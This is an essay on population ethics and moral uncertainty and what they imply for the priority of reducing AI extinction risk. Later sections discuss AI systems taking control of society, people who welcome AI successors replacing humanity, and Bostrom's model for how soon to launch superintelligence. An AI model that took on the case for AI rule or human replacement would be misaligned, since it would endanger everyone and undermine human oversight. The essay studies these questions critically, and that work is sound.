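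If the background consists mostly of small animals, its average welfare is probably close to zero, since most of them die young. Tarsney and Thomas think it may well be slightly negative. If the background consists mostly of advanced civilisations, they see no good basis for saying whether the average is high or low.

If the average welfare of background lives is near zero, a long future becomes important again, but variable-value views then have an implication they were meant to avoid. With enough background lives at welfare 0, adding a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than adding ten billion excellent lives. If the background average is negative, even adding enough lives that are not worth living can be better than adding the excellent ones. The preprint describes a hypothetical case in which total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy exploit the effect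 of background lives. They breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send proof to the average utilitarians of the Milky Way, who then have to choose almost as total utilitarians would.

Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounted view, which ranks lives from worst off to best off and gives each less weight than the one before, is an exception. When the background population is large, it approaches a view that gives absolute priority to the worse off. If a great many background lives have welfare 100, then on this view adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 comes after all the background lives in the ranking and so counts for almost nothing.

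In the worked example, 10¹³ animals at welfare 0 all come before the humans. They reduce the weight of every human life by the same factor, about 22,000, so the benefit to present people and the value of survival both shrink by that factor. The break-even cut therefore stays at 1 in 2,000, however many such animals there are. A version of the view whose weights never fall below some positive minimum does converge with the total view.

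### One more happy professor

In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (2024), Spears and Stefánsson make a different argument, which doesn't depend on animals or aliens. They ask us to imagine that humanity's future is vast and that people in it live far better than anyone does now. They then ask whether one more happy present-day professor, whose existence affects nobody else, would make history as a whole worse. They expect most readers to say no.

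On a variable-value view, adding the professor lowers the average but slightly increases g. For the addition not to make things worse, g must still be rising quickly even though the population is already enormous. A g like that is close to the total view's straight line.

Spears and Stefánsson consider a history with 1.2 × 10¹¹ past lives at welfare 1, a billion excellent present-day lives at 2, and a trillion future lives at 10. They use g(N) = 1 − e^(−N/α), which stays nearly linear for longer when α is larger. Adding one more life at welfare 2 makes this history worse unless α is at least 2.35 trillion, in which case g has reached at most 38% of its maximum.

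They then compare ten billion excellent lives with a larger population whose members each have 1% as much welfare. On the total view, the larger population is better once it exceeds 1 trillion. The threshold is 1.30 trillion on the calibrated variable-value view and 1.13 trillion on a rank-discounted view calibrated in the same way. Someone who rejects the total view because of such comparisons therefore gains very little by adopting either of these views.

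A trillion future lives is a modest assumption, and a longer future makes the result stronger. With 10¹⁷ future lives at welfare 10, α has to be about 2.3 × 10¹⁷, and the larger population needs only about two million more people than a trillion. In the worked example about extinction, the test requires that adding a life at welfare 2 to the long future not make things worse. K then has to be at least 4 × 10¹⁷, and the break-even cut becomes about 1 in 89 million.

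Someone who has already given up Mere Addition might accept that the professor's life makes such a good history very slightly worse. Spears and Stefánsson concede that one could instead cap how much value one person's welfare can contribute. Future lives could then be far better than the professor's without counting for much more. But some enormous gains to people who are already well off would have no value at all. The cap would also have to be tight, because with 10¹⁷ future lives, K would still have to be at least 10¹⁶ if each life could count for even 10% more than the professor's.

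### Does the past change what the next million years are worth?

The philosopher Nick Beckstead argues more directly against diminishing value in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He defends Period Independence, the claim that what one period adds to the value of history doesn't depend on what happens in other periods. Rival models, in which further good periods add less and less value, are called "capped" if they limit the total and "diminishing" if they don't.

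Capped models fit the common intuition that a chance to settle one more planet for another billion years matters more if civilisation has lasted a billion years than if it has lasted 100 trillion. Beckstead suspects that this intuition comes from wrongly judging by proportions. In one experiment, people preferred a programme that would save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to one that would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000.

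An example with a much longer future counts heavily against a cap on the value of history. Suppose our descendants learn, after 100 trillion years, that they could flourish for another 10⁸⁰ years. If the value of history is already near the cap, those extra years would add almost nothing. Settling one more planet would also have almost no upside, but life there might still go badly, so it would be better not to settle it even if its prospects were excellent. Raising the cap whenever more value is possible avoids these results, but then the value of a history depends on options that nobody took.

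Hurka's own version caps value only within each period, which creates a different problem. It implies that delaying someone's birth until a less crowded time can be better, even if the delay makes that person's life worse and benefits nobody.

Beckstead also thinks it absurd that discoveries about the distant past could greatly reduce the importance of survival. Suppose world leaders decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, and scientists then find that a flourishing civilisation far away planted life on Earth. On a capped model, that discovery could make the system much less important.

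The background argument partly answers this objection, because the discovery reduces the value of helping present people too. Beckstead makes the same point about diminishing models. If an extra good period is already worth only 1% of what the first one was, the value of every option shrinks by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. But our own interests don't shrink. If morality allows us to weigh them against the general good, then in a large enough universe we could have no duty to help the poor.

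Diminishing value therefore undermines the priority of the far future only if extra periods become almost worthless, and only if this happens soon on a cosmic scale but hasn't happened already. If their value levels off at 10% of the original, or if a cap takes effect only after hundreds of trillions of years, the far future is still overwhelmingly important.

The worked example with K at 10¹² and no animals does meet those conditions, but it has the kind of early limit Beckstead finds least plausible. The argument against such a limit relies on intuitions about extreme scenarios, and Beckstead accepts that every model conflicts with some of these intuitions. One clear advantage of capped models over Period Independence is that they don't imply that we should risk everything for a tiny chance of something vastly better.

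## Does the priority on AI risk depend on the future's size?

Every view described so far has some implication that most people find hard to accept, so anyone deciding how much to spend on AI risk has to do so while unsure which view is right. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, treat this uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, they multiply its value under each theory by our credence in that theory, then add up the results to get the option's expected moral value.

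The alternative of following whichever theory seems most likely could lead someone with only 10% credence in that theory to choose an option that they are 90% sure is much worse than another.

### Why the total view tends to win

If the possible future population is large enough, the ranking of options by expected moral value follows the total view, however little credence we give that view. This is because, as the possible population grows, the loss from extinction grows without limit on the total view but levels off near a ceiling on a variable-value view.

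The worked example set K at 10¹² and assumed 10¹⁷ future lives. The break-even risk reduction was 1 in 2,000 on the variable-value view and 1 in 100 million on the total view. If we give the variable-value view 99% credence and the total view 1%, and assume that both agree on how much a life adds when few people exist, the break-even risk reduction is about 1 in 2.2 million.

Critical-level views also have unlimited stakes, and Greaves and Ord show that someone with credence in several of them should act as if all that credence were in a single one. The total view is a critical-level view with a level of zero, so someone with 40% credence in it and 10% in a view with a level of 5 should act as if they had 50% credence in a view with a level of 1. If future lives seem likely to fall below the combined level, the same reasoning is an argument against a long future.

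In a more realistic example, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity lasts another million years with seven billion people per century, and that present people can cut extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 if each gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. They leave out any deaths among present people. A person-affecting view, which judges outcomes only by their effects on people who exist anyway, opposes this sacrifice. The total view favours it 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it, so the total view prevails if our credence in it is more than about 1% of our credence in the person-affecting view.

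These results depend on how we compare value across theories. Sixteen people with welfare 25 are better than four people with welfare 50 by 200 units on the total view, but worse by 25 on the average view. If we give the two views equal credence, the larger group has the higher expected value. But if we multiply every value on the average view by a million, which doesn't change how that view ranks outcomes, the smaller group has the higher expected value. Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons across theories are meaningless.

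Greaves and Ord reply that theories often share enough content to fix a common scale. For example, the total view and a person-affecting view can assign the same value to curing someone who is already alive. Another approach scales the theories to give each equal influence. If we scale the two views in the worked example so that survival matters equally on both, the break-even cut goes back to about 1 in 2,000. Greaves and Ord accept that the total view prevails much less easily under methods like this, and I see no neutral way to choose between the methods.

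Variable-value views were meant to follow the total view in small populations and the average view in large ones. Splitting credence between the total and average views does the reverse, which should trouble anyone drawn to variable-value views. It can also lead us to choose a vast population of lives barely above the combined critical level over any population of excellent lives, even if we are nearly certain that the vast population is worse. Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to take that as evidence against the method, at least when the credences are extremely small.

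### Is this fanaticism?

Fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous value to the certainty of a large one. The standard illustration is Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger promises you as much happiness as you ask for in return for your wallet. However unlikely the promise is, you can ask for enough happiness that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Greaves and Ord think the case of extinction is more like buying home insurance, which is sensible even though the chance of a claim is well under 1%. They don't think an honest enquirer could have a combined credence much below 1% in the total and critical-level views.

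The probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny either, according to many people who work on AI. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

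One person's effect on that probability is tiny. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI, a $100 donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 10% instead of their 0.1%, the donation's chance is only one in ten billion. But ten million such donations together have a one-in-a-thousand chance, and few people would call it fanatical for a government to act on that. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities therefore has to explain whether the donor's chance or the group's counts.

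The charge of fanaticism is more apt when the estimate of the future's size depends on a small credence, for example, when a 0.01% credence in settling the Milky Way dominates the calculation.

Still, fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose you are certain to get a very good outcome, but can swap it for a 99% chance of one a thousand times better and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people who care about the size of the benefit would think the swap worthwhile. You could then give up 1% of your remaining chance for an outcome a thousand times better again, and so on. After 1,375 swaps, your chance of getting anything is below one in a million, though each swap looked like an improvement. To avoid this conclusion, you have to say either that at some point no outcome is good enough to justify giving up another 1% of your chance, or that a series of improvements may not add up to an improvement.

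A ceiling on value blocks the swaps, but Beckstead points out that it leads to extreme caution when things are going very well. A limit on how bad things can get leads to extreme risk-taking when they are going very badly. Beckstead finds no consistent way to avoid all these problems, and recommends that we keep using our inconsistent principles "tastefully" until someone finds a better set.

### If unborn happy people don't count

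People who hold person-affecting views reject the basic premise of the argument from size. They reason that bringing someone into existence can't make that person better off, because there is no alternative in which that person is worse off. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* identifies them as the main group who deny that it matters whether future people exist. *The asymmetry and the far future* suggests that such disagreements explain much of the division within effective altruism between those who work on the far future and those who work on global poverty.

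Most people drawn to these views think we have no reason to create a child merely because the child would be happy, but a strong reason not to create one who would be miserable. Philosophers call this pair of claims the procreative asymmetry. Taken literally, it implies that almost any long future is worse than extinction, since some future people will be miserable and the happy ones can't make up for it.

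Beckstead considers such a case, in which nearly everyone in the future would have a good life and a few would not, and treats the verdict in favour of extinction as a serious objection. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes that the asymmetry leads to that verdict. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, he draws on a working paper in which he argues that the asymmetry doesn't support the view that we should stop having children.

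On a more moderate view, extra people count for something, but less than existing people. Beckstead replies that even at a weight of 1%, the future outweighs the present. At that weight, 10¹⁷ future lives count as much as 10¹⁵ present ones, about 100,000 times the number of people alive. Even the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives counts as much as a hundred times the present population. This reply won't persuade someone who is certain that the right weight is zero. But someone who is only 99% sure of zero is in much the same position as someone who accepts the 1% weight, provided they use expected moral value and the shared scale.

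The moderate view has a problem if it discounts only happy lives, because it can then rank a mostly happy future below extinction. If it counts extra happy lives at 1% of their value and miserable lives at full value, a future is worse than extinction once more than about 1% of its people have lives as bad as the others' lives are good.

### If suffering counts for more

Suffering-focused views reach a similar result without distinguishing between existing and extra people. They hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and the strictest hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. One contributor to *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a collection of short research summaries, sees no compelling reason to assume that every harm has a finite negative value that a large enough benefit could cancel.

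Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* derives such a limit from premises that many people would accept, including that adding happy lives makes an outcome worse if enough miserable lives come with them, and that some population of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives only slightly worse than nothing. Together with some assumptions about how rankings work, these premises imply that no amount of wellbeing can compensate for sufficiently severe suffering.

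On views like this, a larger future can multiply the harm. The stakes also grow without limit, so the total view can't simply outweigh them as it outweighs a view on which value has a ceiling. The conclusion then depends on how much suffering the future would contain. Another contributor to the same collection argues that extreme cases determine the future's expected value, and that people or machines are more likely to aim for good outcomes than bad ones, which favours survival. This argument supports survival more strongly on the total view than on a strict suffering-focused view, on which a mostly splendid future could still be a disaster. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Mogensen explained that he takes these arguments seriously but thinks we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

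### Surviving or doing better

Money for AI safety can go towards preventing human extinction or towards making the future better if humanity survives. If value has an upper limit, preventing extinction may matter less compared with helping present people, but more compared with improving the future.

In the worked example, a surviving humanity with 10¹⁴ future lives reaches 99% of the ceiling. A thousand times as many lives would add only 1%, while on the total view those extra lives account for nearly all the larger future's value. But the formula multiplies g by average welfare, so raising future welfare from 10 to 20 still doubles the value of history. Survival secures most of the attainable value only if the value of average welfare also has a ceiling that is easy to reach. Hurka's V2 gives gains in average welfare diminishing value but doesn't require a limit.

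William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that it also matters whether bad things count separately from good ones. If they do, a civilisation that has reached the limit on value from good things could still lose much of its value through a small amount of suffering or cruelty.

Bostrom's rule for people who care about the far future was to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. This rule makes most sense if nearly every possible future is either close to the best or close to worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk*, also from Forethought, calls this assumption Dichotomy and rejects it, partly because different groups may divide up the future's resources, with some using them well and others badly, which would make the future's value fall between the two extremes. It also responds to the worry that the effects of anything we do apart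 from preventing catastrophe will fade over time, arguing that values and institutions could become locked in during this century.

### If AIs would inherit the future

The argument from size assumes that extinction leaves the future empty. An AI that killed everyone might then fill the galaxy with minds it created, and on the total view it makes no difference in principle whether those minds are human. Beckstead counts any valuable successors as part of "humanity". *Discussion Thread*, an online debate on whether to prioritise survival, likewise defined "our" extinction as that of all intelligent life originating on Earth, on the view that most of the expected value lay in worlds with flourishing digital minds.

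Dan Hendrycks, who works on AI safety, thinks this makes utilitarianism dangerous in the hands of AI companies. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge of society. Employees who believed that AIs would produce far more wellbeing might still release systems able to take control, accepting some risk of human extinction. He acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names want humans to die out. He also quotes an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior.

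Estimates of the future's size show how tempting AI rule could be. The Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵ digital lives but only 10³⁶ biological ones. On the total view, if the lives are equally good, a one-in-a-billion chance of the digital lives is worth as much as the certainty of the biological ones. But a surviving humanity might also create digital minds, so the comparison favours AI rule only if humans would refuse to.

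In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of the article, several people replied that utilitarians have good reasons to want humans to survive, since AIs might be incapable of wellbeing or might suffer. One commenter stressed that a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals, so even someone who wanted a galaxy of happy machines would have to solve the alignment problem first. Another answered that an AI could be very good at maximising its own wellbeing and still wipe us out.

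I think the commenters are right about present priorities, since nobody knows how to make successors whose lives would go well. But this defence of human survival depends on facts about AIs that could change. A low ceiling on the value that numbers can add weakens the case for replacing us with more numerous successors, because 10³⁶ lives already reach the ceiling, but it doesn't weaken the case for successors whose average welfare would be much higher than ours.

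### Counting only people alive now

The future's size would matter little to the priority on AI risk if saving people alive today were reason enough. The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes that case in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He says that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a cut of 0.1 percentage points gives 8.2 million.

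Whether that makes AI safety a better use of money than other causes depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% and that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk, a reduction of 1 in 100,000. This would save about 82,000 present lives in expectation, at roughly $12,000 each, whereas mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000. If the chance is 10% and $1 billion still removes 1% of the risk, the cost falls to about $120 per life. AI safety and the nets cost the same per life when the chance is about 0.3%. The weak point is still the guess about how much $1 billion can reduce the risk.

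Governments accept a much higher cost per life saved. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending by the United States. They estimate that a decade of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI would cost less than $400 billion and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If such a catastrophe would kill everyone, these measures would save about 330,000 American lives in expectation, at no more than about $1.2 million each. US agencies commonly value a life saved at around $10 million.

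An argument based on saving present lives justifies less spending on AI risk than the argument from the future's size, because it gives no reason to keep spending once the cost per present life saved gets too high.

It can also point towards building advanced AI faster. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of existing people. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could keep death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now beats never launching when

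(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety improves. During each day of delay, 170,000 people die, so in most of his models the best wait is a few years at most, and often months. The best wait is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting gains little. Discounting later years of life usually lengthens it. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to move quickly until the technology is ready, then pause briefly before full deployment.

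His figures limit how far Gowers's apply. If a successful launch would end the deaths now occurring, delaying it by more than 48 days would lose more present lives than a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk would save. In a year's delay, about 62 million lives would be lost, so the delay would have to cut the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point to save as many.

With 10¹⁷ future lives, the total view requires a cut in extinction risk of only about 1 in 115 million to justify the same year's delay, even if each person who dies loses 1,400 years of life. The variable-value view in the worked example requires a cut about as small. People would gain those extra years only if humanity survived, and the formula would then average them over 10¹⁷ other lives. So the size of the future greatly affects how long we should wait, and diminishing value does little to change that.

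Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says that his models don't amount to a policy recommendation. A reply in the online discussion of the paper defends the person-affecting stance only as one possible part of a more complex view. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that politicians might take Bostrom's reasoning literally.

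### What the public thinks

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's comparison on 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Participants judged which step was worse, from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people, or from that catastrophe to one that kills everyone. Most thought humanity should prevent extinction, but in the basic version given to the British public, only 23% agreed with Parfit that the second step was worse.

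That share rose to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and to 50% when the question described the long-term consequences. It reached 77% when participants learned that survivors would go on to build a far better world. People seem to focus on the immediate deaths unless something draws their attention away, and they respond more to the prospect of a good future than to that of a merely long one.

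*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on the principles underlying people's judgments about populations. On average, participants thought it good to create happy lives and bad to create unhappy ones, contrary to the strict person-affecting view. They judged a population good overall only if it had more happy people than unhappy ones. They cared about both total and average welfare, and some preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. Their preference for the higher total grew stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.
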